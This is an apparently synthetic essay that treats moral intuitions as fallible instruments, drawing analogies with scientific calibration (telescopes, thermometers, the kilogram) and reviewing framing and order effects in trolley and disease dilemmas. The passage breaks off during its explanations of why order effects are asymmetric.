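# Moral intuitions as fallible instruments, and whether reflective equilibrium can calibrate them

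## Moral intuitions considered as instrument readings

A moral intuition is an immediate judgment or impression that an act is right or wrong, not inferred from other beliefs. Moral philosophers use intuitions as evidence for and against ethical theories, roughly as scientists use instrument readings. As with any instrument, we can ask how accurate the readings are and whether anyone can correct them. Psychologists have found that moral judgments shift with the wording of a case and the order in which cases are presented, and that they change from one week to the next. Some philosophers argue that evolution has also distorted these judgments in ways that everyone shares. The best-known remedy is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments and principles to one another until they agree. AI developers face the same problem when they train systems on human moral judgments.

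Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant, has waited five years and has one elderly dependent. Patient B would gain twenty years, has waited three and has no elderly dependents. They also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put this choice and dozens of others to 82 people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The answers split almost evenly between A and B. More oddly, some people gave the kidney to one patient in one session and to the other in a later session, although only the layout on the screen had changed.

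Suppose someone chose patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday. The later answer isn't necessarily better, since it might come from further thought or from tiredness. Taking the more frequent answer over ten sessions would show the hospital what this person usually thinks, but not who should get the kidney. The reversal may not even be a mistake, because the survey forced a choice and a person who thought the two claims equal may have picked at random. Random picks between equals can't explain every reversal, though. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, and offered a midpoint labelled "Neither". Some people still crossed from one side of it to the other within about a week.

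### Intuitions, considered judgments and theories

In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) gives the example of torturing a cat. Anyone who considers the act judges immediately, without consulting other beliefs, that it would be wrong. "Immediately" here means "without inference", so an intuition need not be fast, and a complicated case may take a while to absorb, as a complicated painting does. Judgments shaped by a religious upbringing or by years of commitment to a moral theory can also be intuitions.

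Philosophers disagree about whether an intuition is a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* describes one view on which it is a "seeming", the intellectual counterpart of the way things look. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and an act might similarly seem wrong to someone who has concluded that it isn't. This view fits the comparison with instruments well, because one can read a number off a dial without believing it.

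A considered judgment, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is a moral judgment that someone makes calmly and confidently, with adequate information and no personal stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up these conditions as having the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Considered judgments only partly overlap with intuitions. A snap verdict during a quarrel is an intuition that fails Rawls's conditions, while a conclusion that a calm, informed person reaches through long argument can be a considered judgment without being an intuition.

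Moral intuitions, like instrument readings, serve as evidence against theories. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross used an intuition to attack the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. On that view, one ought to break the promise. Ross thought that hardly anyone, on reflection, would find this self-evident.

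Defenders of the view reply that the sums leave out effects on trust. Keeping a promise strengthens the general trust on which promising depends, and breaking one weakens it. If the gain is *x* and the loss is *y*, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + *x* units and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*, so keeping it comes out ahead. Ross answered with a case in which breaking the promise brings the other person 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z* units, where *z* is some tiny amount. Subtracting the damage *y* leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is still more than 1,000 + *x*. The theory therefore still requires breaking a promise for the slightest net gain, and the same intuition counts against it. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. The duty to keep it seems to remain even though nobody's trust in promises is at stake.

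The reasoning works like a scientific test, in which a theory loses credit when one of its implications conflicts with an observation. Ross drew the parallel explicitly, calling the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics". These data are closer to considered judgments than to first impressions. Ross accepted that some of these convictions are illusory, as some perceptions are, but held that one should reject them only when they conflict with convictions that stand up better to reflection.

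Not everyone accepts data of this kind. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggested in 1974 that we would do best to forget our particular moral judgments, because they probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups to survive. McMahan accepts that physics has overturned many common-sense beliefs that felt obvious, but he doubts that this sets a precedent for ethics. People give up common sense for physics because physical theories explain, predict and give control over nature. No moral theory has credentials like that, and philosophers do not even agree on what would count as credentials. Conflict with a moral theory is therefore a much weaker reason to abandon an intuition than conflict with physics is to abandon common sense.

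### Switch, Push and Drop

Much of the evidence about moral intuitions comes from variations on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. In it, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get out of the way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) used three versions in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*.

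| Case | What the agent does | Part played by the one death | Hands on the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person | Side effect | No |
| Push | Pushes a person into the trolley's path, which stops it | Means | Yes |
| Drop | Pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, which stops it | Means | No |

Many people think it is permissible to divert the trolley in Switch but wrong to push the person in Push, though one person dies and five live in both cases. The principle usually proposed to explain the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.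 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the bad effect must not produce the good one; and the reason for allowing the bad effect must be serious enough.

Switch passes. Turning a trolley is morally neutral in itself, and saving five lives is a serious reason for accepting the loss of one. The agent foresees the death on the sidetrack but does not need it, since the five would be just as safe if the sidetrack were empty. In Push, the victim's body stops the trolley. Without the victim, the five would die, so the harm to the one is a means of saving them. Push therefore fails the third condition, and Drop fails it for the same reason.

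Push differs from Switch in two ways, since the agent both uses the victim as a means and touches the victim. Drop serves as a control because it removes the physical contact and keeps everything that matters to the doctrine of double effect. If people judge Drop less harshly than Push, they are responding to physical contact, which the doctrine treats as irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier experiments in which both factors influenced ordinary people's judgments. Lombrozo (2009) notes that people almost never mention double effect when asked to justify their verdicts. Their verdicts therefore don't look like conclusions from the doctrine, which is better treated as a hypothesis about what influences the verdicts.

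Applying the hypothesis requires deciding whether a death was intended or only foreseen, and that decision may itself depend on moral disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who swerves a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people might call that death intended but call the death in Switch a mere side effect, although the mechanics are the same. If people choose the description because of a moral verdict they have already reached, the description can't explain that verdict.

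Thomson, one of the best-known writers on Switch, changed her verdict even on this supposedly easy case. In papers of 1976 and 1985 she treated diverting the trolley as permissible, but in 2008 she argued that it would be wrong for a bystander to do it. Unlike the kidney reversals, this one came with an argument, and changing one's mind for a reason is not worrying in itself. But at least one of her two verdicts was mistaken, and confidence and expertise did not prevent the mistake.

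### Two bathroom scales

The terms for classifying such errors come from measurement. Suppose a person who weighs exactly 70 kilograms owns two bathroom scales. Four weighings on the old scale give 69.2, 70.9, 70.4 and 69.5. Four on the new one give 73.0, 73.1, 72.9 and 73.0. The old scale's readings vary, but their average is correct. The new scale seems more reliable because its readings are so consistent, but they are all about three kilograms too high.

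Each reading is a sum of three parts:

reading = true value + bias + random error

Random error varies from reading to reading and tends to cancel out when one averages the readings. Bias is error in a constant direction, which averaging does not reduce. With *n* independent readings, the typical random error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred weighings cut it to a tenth. A hundred weighings on the new scale would give a very precise average of 73, with the same bias as a single weighing. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, uses "systematic error" for the part that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and notes that people can correct for it once they know what it is.

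An instrument is repeatable if it gives the same result each time it measures the same thing, and reliable if it tends to give correct results. The new scale is repeatable but unreliable. Psychologists often use "reliability" to mean repeatability. A questionnaire has good "test-retest reliability" if people's scores on two occasions match, whether or not either score is correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong use the word both for agreement between two sessions and for being likely to be correct, so a reader who misses the switch could mistake evidence that intuitions are repeatable for evidence that they are correct.

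Poor repeatability guarantees some error, because incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be right. The same is true when the circumstances or their description change in ways that obviously make no moral difference. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, observes that someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to thinking so when a narrator with a Scottish accent describes the case, and when the description speaks of saving five instead of killing one. Good repeatability, however, does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose one of the two kidney patients ought to get the kidney, and a person chooses A in nine sessions out of ten. That person is right 90 percent of the time if the answer is A and 10 percent of the time if it is B, and the consistency of the choices does not help to determine which.

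Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment amount to rules about when to take a reading, like standing still on a bathroom scale before looking at the dial. They should reduce some errors, such as those caused by panic or self-interest. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can satisfy all of them and still be confident and grossly wrong.

Correcting the new scale's three-kilogram error requires calibration, which means finding out how its readings relate to what it measures and adjusting for the difference. This is easy with a bathroom scale. If a 20-kilogram weight reads 23, and a few other known weights also read three kilograms too high, one subtracts three from later readings. The procedure requires weights one already knows and a clear idea of what the instrument is supposed to measure. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler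 and colleagues, 2001) emphasises the second requirement even for physical quantities. Both requirements are hard to meet in ethics. Ross conceded that we have no more direct access to the facts about right and wrong than by thinking about them, so there is nothing obvious to use as the known weight. Philosophers also disagree about what a moral intuition measures, if it measures anything.

### What the readings might be readings of

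Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Ross, for example, held that the moral order is "part of the fundamental nature of the universe", just as the structures of geometry and arithmetic are. On this view, an intuition about the kidney is a reading of a fact about who ought to have it, and the intuition is wrong when it doesn't match that fact. The whole human race could share the same error, just as every scale in a batch could read three kilograms high despite the factory's quality label.

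Constructivists hold that moral truth consists in what would follow from people's own values or standpoint under suitable reflection. On this view, an intuition is a reading of a person's own values, which that person may be unable to put into words. Rawls similarly wrote of principles as characterising a person's "moral sensibility". A realist can agree that intuitions reveal a person's sensibility, but the constructivist adds that no further fact could make that sensibility mistaken. The kidney survey has this kind of target, since Boerstler and colleagues wanted to know how well such surveys capture participants' own "true moral preferences".

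For a constructivist, error is still possible, but it is a kind of misreading of oneself. Someone who cares most about years of life saved might choose patient A because it is late and they noticed A's details first. They might also be biased, favouring patients of normal weight every time out of a distaste they would disown on reflection. Unlike the bathroom scale's readings, the two answers can also differ without either being a misreading, because the person's values may have changed between Monday and Thursday or may never have been definite enough to favour either patient.

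A third possibility is that moral intuitions don't measure anything. Error theorists hold that moral claims purport to state facts that do not exist, so no act is right or wrong. Intuitions could then be perfectly consistent and still detect nothing. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing anything. On the simplest versions, a moral judgment cannot be accurate or inaccurate, although attitudes can still clash. More elaborate versions, known as quasi-realism, allow us to call moral judgments correct or mistaken, so the question of whether intuitions are mistaken arises again.

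The choice between realism and constructivism affects what disagreement proves. For a realist, if one doctor judges that the kidney must go to A and another that it must go to B, at least one of them is wrong, and the same holds for one doctor who changes from A to B. A constructivist can say that both doctors are right, each by their own values, and will find error more readily in the doctor who changes. (Some constructivists, following Kant, think that every rational agent's standpoint leads to the same answers, and they side with the realist here.)

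Whether moral truth is independent of people's values also matters for averaging. A realist who thinks that people's errors are independent has good reason to pool a thousand answers to the kidney question, since the random errors will largely cancel and leave the truth plus whatever bias the thousand people share. If moral truth instead depends on each person's values, and those values differ, pooling is more like averaging the weights of a thousand people. The mean is precise but may not match anyone's weight. A hospital might still follow the pooled answer for other reasons, such as democratic ones, but not because errors cancel.

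## How scientific instruments are calibrated

A 20-kilogram weight can reveal a faulty bathroom scale only if somebody has already measured the weight with another instrument, which was checked against another weight, and so on. From 1889 to 2019 the chain ended at a platinum-alloy cylinder in Paris, whose mass was one kilogram by definition. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes how metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, compared the cylinder with other prototypes and found that their masses had drifted apart. By definition the cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram, but metrologists suspected that it had changed, because metal picks up contaminants from the air and can lose a little material when someone uses or cleans it.

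When metrologists checked the International Prototype Kilogram, the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram until 2019, they had no truer kilogram to compare it with. They relied on comparisons among several cylinders and on what they knew about how metal gains and loses mass. Most chains of calibration end this way. Nobody can look up the true value, so scientists have to judge their instruments using other fallible instruments and theories.

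### Galileo's telescope

In January 1610 Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter with a telescope he had built. In March he published the discovery, along with pictures of mountains and craters on our moon. His critics wanted to know whether these things were really in the sky or were produced by the telescope. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who thinks we can calibrate a telescope but not a philosophical intuition, says the proper answer was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance. Galileo's telescope passed that test on towers, which people could inspect up close. But Edouard Machery, quoted in Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, points out that nobody could inspect the mountains of the moon. Things in the heavens might have been different in kind from things on earth, so a telescope that worked on towers might have failed on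 them.

Martin Horky, a Bohemian mathematician who was assistant to the astronomer Antonio Magini in Bologna, exploited this gap. He attended a demonstration of the telescope that Galileo gave there. According to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, he maintained that the new moons were an optical illusion and published a pamphlet against them the same year. The suspicion was reasonable, since early lenses were poor and a bad lens can produce spots of light that aren't there. By the summer, Wootton writes in *Galileo's telescopes*, some of the philosophers and mathematicians whom Galileo had invited to look had refused, and others had looked and failed to see what he was talking about. One man in Venice did see the moons several times, but he announced that they couldn't be planets because they always stayed close to Jupiter, sometimes ahead of it and sometimes behind, which is roughly how moons behave.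 Galileo complained about this to Johannes Kepler in a letter that appears in Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*.

The dispute nevertheless ended quickly. In *Replication or Monopoly?*, Biagioli dates its end to 17 December 1610, when the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome confirmed Galileo's claims. Kepler had seen Jupiter's moons in late August and early September through one of Galileo's telescopes. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, had seen them as early as May through a telescope he built himself. Galileo did little to help others confirm his claims. He feared that rivals would beat him to the next discovery, so his book left out the size and focal length of his lenses and how he ground them. This secrecy made Santini's confirmation more independent. Santini had received neither a telescope nor lens-grinding instructions from Galileo,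 so he is unlikely to have copied a flaw in Galileo's lenses.

The behaviour of Jupiter's moons makes it hard to believe that they came from a defect common to all telescopes, including Santini's. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), argues that a primitive telescope might well produce stray spots of light, but not spots that undergo eclipses and move like a small planetary system. The spots even obey Kepler's third law, so *R*³/*T*² is the same for all four moons, where *R* is a moon's distance from Jupiter and *T* is the time it takes to orbit. Callisto, the outermost, is about 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io, the innermost, and takes about 9.43 times as long to orbit. The cube of 4.46 and the square of 9.43 are both about 89. Flaws in a lens would be very unlikely to produce this match. Kepler didn't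 publish the law until 1619, so this check came too late to influence the debate of 1610.

The moon's mountains took longer to gain acceptance. By March 1611, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*, the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius had confirmed Jupiter's moons but still would not accept that our moon's surface was rough. Aristotle had taught that the moon was a perfect sphere, so its mountains could not fit into an Aristotelian universe, although the other discoveries could with some persuasion. Clavius used the same kind of instrument for both observations, so his theory of the heavens must have affected which results he accepted.

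### The thermometer

People could check a telescope by looking at a tower without it, but nobody can see a temperature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how physicists learned to measure it anyway. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer-maker kept a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*). The remedy was to find fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The melting of ice and the boiling of water were candidates, but checking whether water always boils at the same temperature requires a thermometer that already works. In fact, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and in a clean, smooth vessel it can get much hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling.

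Suppose that the fixed points are good enough. The maker marks 0 where the fluid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and divides the space between into equal degrees. If *V* is the volume of the fluid, and *V*₀ and *V*₁₀₀ are its volumes at the two marks, then

reading = 100 × (*V* − *V*₀) / (*V*₁₀₀ − *V*₀)

This reading is the correct temperature only if the fluid expands by the same amount for every degree. To find out whether it does, one would have to warm it in equal steps of temperature, and nobody can tell that the steps are equal without a thermometer. Chang calls this circle the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that it concerns a law, in this case the law that connects volume with temperature. The choice of fluid makes a large difference, as figures from Chang's book in the NYU notes show:

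| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Thermometers that use different fluids agree at 0 and 100 degrees only because their makers set them to match at those points. In between they disagree, so at most one can be right. Physicists could have declared mercury correct by convention, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, scientists have tended to choose their standards for empirical reasons and to replace them when they found better ones.

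In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. If a place has only one temperature at a time, two mercury thermometers with different readings there can't both be correct. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers, which use the expansion of air, stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities.

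This was a good reason to reject mercury as the standard, but a weaker reason to trust air. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers might be wrong in the same way. Regnault had shown that air thermometers agreed with one another, but only up to about 340°C.

According to Chang, physicists got further by using crude standards to build better ones, then using the better ones to correct the crude ones. People first judged hot and cold by touch. They accepted thermoscopes, devices that show whether one thing is warmer than another without giving a number, partly because thermoscopes mostly agreed with touch. Thermoscopes then exposed the limits of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Thermometers with numbers improved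 on thermoscopes and let physicists test theories of heat more precisely. By the middle of the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, could use such a theory to define temperature without reference to any particular fluid, and physicists could estimate how far air departs from perfectly even expansion.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration", and he describes it as a spiral rather than a circle because it revises the standard that people start from. It isn't guaranteed to succeed. Thermoscopes might have disagreed with touch nearly everywhere, or every type of thermometer might have failed Regnault's test.

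Agreement counted for more when it held between methods that had little in common. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns, which would destroy an ordinary thermometer, by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang judged that each rival method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that the rivals' main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement was some evidence of accuracy, because there is no obvious reason why methods based on cooling metal and expanding air would be wrong by the same amount.

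### Calibration as modelling

In *Calibration*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2017) describes calibration as modelling the measuring process, and argues that it is more than matching one instrument to another. The model connects an "indication", the state in which the instrument ends up, with an "outcome", a claim about the thing measured. If a person stands on a scale and the needle points to 73, the needle's position is the indication, and the claim that the person weighs 70 kilograms is the outcome. To reach that outcome, one has to know what happens between the person and the needle.

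A steel ruler shows how such a model can correct a bias. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for every degree Celsius. If a one-metre ruler is exact at 20°C, then at 40°C it is 0.24 millimetres too long. Its marks are too far apart, so its readings are too low, and one corrects them like this:

true length = reading × (1 + 0.000012 × 20)

A rod that measures 1,000 millimetres on the warm ruler is therefore 1,000.24 millimetres long. Making this correction requires a thermometer and a theory of the instrument, not a perfect metre. A theory of the instrument is an account of how it responds to what it measures, and hence of where one can trust its readings. Boyd gives Tal's example of a caliper, whose jaws close on an object to measure its width. The simple way to calibrate it is to close the jaws on blocks of known width and adjust the scale. A more accurate way also accounts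 for the roughness of the contact, the resolution of the display and the temperature of the object.

Tal thinks that scientists judge accuracy by whether different instruments, each interpreted through its own model, give compatible outcomes, since nobody has access to true values. Boyd agrees with much of this but objects that compatibility isn't enough. Predictions can agree with one another whatever the world is like, especially if people have adjusted them to agree. A caliper provides evidence about a block because the block stopped the jaws. Regnault's comparisons likewise provided evidence because the heat of the bath had acted on his thermometers. Equally close agreement would have provided none if he had produced it merely by adjusting their scales until they matched.

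### Theory-laden observation

Anyone who corrects a ruler's reading for temperature uses a theory of heat, so the corrected length depends partly on that theory. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when what people observe, or what they take it to show, depends on theories they already accept. The English astronomer Thomas Harriot looked at the moon through a telescope a few months before Galileo and drew it as spotted, not rugged. Biagioli cites an argument by Terrie Bloom that Harriot could see the spots as signs of an uneven surface only after he had read Galileo's book.

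If observations depend on theories, a theory might pass a test only because the testers assumed it when they read their instruments. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the experiment seems to assume its own conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a solution from Franklin and his colleagues, which is to calibrate the mercury thermometer against one that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume. The gas thermometer also depends on theory, but not on the law of thermal expansion.

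Scientists can't always keep an instrument so independent of the theory it tests. The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the example of John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions, which at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Chemists assumed that the law was right and used it to improve their techniques. This looks like doctoring the evidence. The best defence is that an improved technique also has to work on questions that nobody used the law to settle, because otherwise the chemists couldn't have told whether they were correcting errors or forcing the results to fit the law.

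### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that testing a new kind of instrument is circular. Scientists have to know that the instrument works to know whether its results are correct, but they have to see whether its results are correct to know that it works. Collins calls this the "experimenters' regress". He argues that no formal criterion can break it, and that scientists end it by negotiation, influenced by their careers and other interests.

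A dispute over air pumps in the 1660s fits his description well. Air pressure normally holds up the liquid in a barometer, so the liquid should fall when a pump removes the surrounding air. Christiaan Huygens found that water purged of dissolved air stayed up in his pump. He thought this showed that the pump was good, but Robert Boyle thought it showed the opposite. Even after seeing the effect in London in 1663, Boyle objected that nobody had put a gauge in the pump, and that enough air might remain to hold up three or four feet of water.

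As Boyd relates, the physicist Michael Nauenberg later repeated the experiments with a modern pump. In 2015 he published an estimate that the old pumps had left behind more than 0.15 of an atmosphere. A full atmosphere holds up about ten metres of water, so 0.15 would hold up about one and a half metres, or five feet. Boyle's guess was good, and, as he had predicted, a separate way of measuring the pressure resolved the circularity, three and a half centuries later.

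Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber's more recent report that he had detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to find. Nobody had a known gravitational wave to test the detectors on. Franklin replies that a surrogate signal will often do. Weber's critics found that their detectors could pick up injected pulses of acoustic energy, while Weber's apparatus could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Weber had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart, and had admitted to a programming error that created false coincidences. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results and did not need to settle the dispute by negotiation.

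Collins can answer that the test assumes that gravitational waves act on a detector as acoustic pulses do. This kind of assumption is trivial for a voltmeter, because one voltage is much like another, but not for an instrument meant to measure something nobody has ever detected. Weber used a different method of analysis because he worried that the usual one would miss real waves, so it mattered that his critics also tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is untypical, and that most experiments have an adequate surrogate. Writing with Franklin in 2016, Collins accepted that such checks are necessary but denied that they are sufficient in deep disputes. The two agree most about ordinary instruments and least about cases in which nobody has an undisputed example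 of the thing to be measured.

### Four tests for a proposed calibration

Scientists have four main resources for calibrating an instrument without access to true values, but they rarely have all four at once. Astronomers couldn't manipulate Jupiter's moons, for example, so Boyd treats manipulation as optional, independent confirmation as desirable, and proper calibration as necessary. Franklin adds that no single strategy or fixed combination guarantees a correct result. A proposal for calibrating moral judgment therefore needn't pass all of the following tests, but the more it fails, the less it resembles calibration in science.

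1. Scientists try the instrument on known targets. A physicist with a new spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, can first measure hydrogen, whose spectrum is familiar. Are there moral questions whose answers we know on some basis other than the judgments we want to check?

2. They compare instruments that work independently. Biologists have seen the same pattern of dense bodies in cells through light microscopes and electron microscopes, which rely on different physical processes and have different faults. Is there a second way of finding out what is right, whose errors would have different causes from those of the first?

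3. They use a theory of the instrument, as one does in correcting a ruler for heat. Do we know how moral judgments respond to moral truth, if they do, well enough to say when they will go wrong and in which direction?

4. They make predictions and intervene. Someone looking at a cell through a microscope can stain it or inject fluid into it, and see whether the image changes as expected. Does the corrected moral judgment imply anything that we could observe or bring about, and that would turn out differently if the judgment were mistaken?

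## How far moral judgments shift with wording, order and time

Regnault compared thermometers of the same type because he had no true temperature to check them against. Psychologists test moral judgments in a similar way. They present the same case twice, change something that should make no moral difference, and see whether the judgment changes. A change caused by rewording the case is called a framing effect, and one caused by the sequence of cases is called an order effect. Psychologists can also ask the same question a week later to see whether the answer changes.

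### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the problem, the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and there are two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

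| Description | Safe programme | Gamble | Chose the safe programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the safe programme is the same in both rows, and so is the gamble. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. A person could reasonably prefer either to save some people for certain or to take a chance on saving everyone. It is much harder to defend choosing the safe programme when the outcomes are described as survivors and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths.

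Some critics deny that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. McDonald, Graves and colleagues reply in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that critics would have to make this objection case by case, and that framing effects still show moral judgments to be unreliable wherever the descriptions are equivalent.

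McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral choice. In most of the experiments, each participant saw only one description, so the researchers compared two groups of people. The average effect was *d* = 0.50, which means that the average answers to the two descriptions differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. By convention, this is a medium effect.

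For a choice between two options, *d* converts roughly into percentages. If half the people who read one description choose the safe programme, a *d* of 0.50 means that about 71 percent of those who read the other description choose it. Tversky and Kahneman's original result, 22 percent against 72, corresponds to a *d* of about 1.2, so later experiments have found a much weaker effect on average, though they have found it repeatedly.

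The true average is probably smaller, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. This bias is easiest to see in small studies, whose results vary a lot by chance, so about as many should fall well below the average as well above it. McDonald and colleagues found many above and few below, along with a suspicious cluster of results that only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for the missing low results, they used trim and fill, which estimates how many are missing and adds made-up ones until the two sides balance. Adding 93 results reduced *d* to 0.22. With an effect of that size, about 60 percent of people in the example above would choose the safe programme, instead of 71 percent.

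This correction is rough because it assumes the gap consists of unpublished studies. Small studies might also find larger effects for other reasons, for instance if researchers chose scenarios already known to produce large effects. The average effect probably lies between 0.22 and 0.50.

Most of this evidence comes from the disease problem and its variants. McDonald and colleagues counted 243 results, of which 116 came from the original problem and 91 from versions with a different catastrophe or different numbers of lives. Only 25 came from scenarios in which nobody's life was at risk. The average effect in those 25 was 0.43, compared with 0.51 in life-and-death scenarios, and the difference could easily be chance. The effect was also about as large outside universities as among students, and online as in the laboratory.

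Wording has had less consistent effects on responses to trolley problems. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that participants were more willing to act when the options were worded in terms of saving people rather than killing them. But they added that the effects of wording and order were "not always large nor did they always appear". *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, a study with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference in trolley dilemma choices between two wordings, and further tests indicated that any effect was very small.

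### Why Switch moves and Push doesn't

Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of their cases. Some participants read Switch first, then a case in which scanning a healthy person's brain would save five dying people but kill the person scanned, and finally one in which a surgeon could cut up a healthy person and give the organs to five patients. Other participants read the same cases in reverse order. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the scan and the surgery hardly changed.

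Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) reanalysed these figures in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* and noticed the same asymmetry in other experiments. In one that Lanteri and colleagues published in 2008, 94 percent of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they judged Switch first, but only 78 percent did when they had just judged Push. Order barely affected acceptance of pushing, which was 46 percent in one order and 48 percent in the other.

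Wiegmann and colleagues ran a new experiment to test the pattern, because a pattern found in old data may be a coincidence. They gave 50 people a series of five trolley cases in which acting would sacrifice one person to save three. Half the participants started with Switch and moved in small steps towards Push, and the other half went in the opposite direction. Another 100 people judged one case each, to show how people rate the cases without seeing others first. The table gives the average agreement with acting, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely").

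| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 4.45 | 1.95 |
| Series starting with Switch | 4.08 | 2.16 |
| Series starting with Push | 2.68 | 2.16 |

The order of the cases reversed the majority verdict on Switch. When it came first, 32 percent of participants disagreed with diverting the trolley, and when it came last, 68 percent did. With only 25 people in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but individual answers show that people carried their disapproval forward much more often than their approval. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 later rejected Switch. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 later rejected Push.

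The same thing happens to professional philosophers, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. Psychologists have three main explanations for the asymmetry.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. For example, a parent has a reason for forbidding a child to play with knives but needs none for letting the child breathe. Someone who starts by condemning the push might therefore think of a principle, such as "You must not kill an innocent person", and then apply it to Switch, where an innocent person is also killed. Someone who starts by approving of Switch has less need of a principle and so has none to apply to Push.

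Another explanation involves emotion. The thought of pushing someone to their death is upsetting, and the feeling might linger while people consider Switch. Switch arouses less feeling, so little carries over to affect the verdict on Push. The reaction to Push may also be strong enough that the verdict stays the same whatever came before it.

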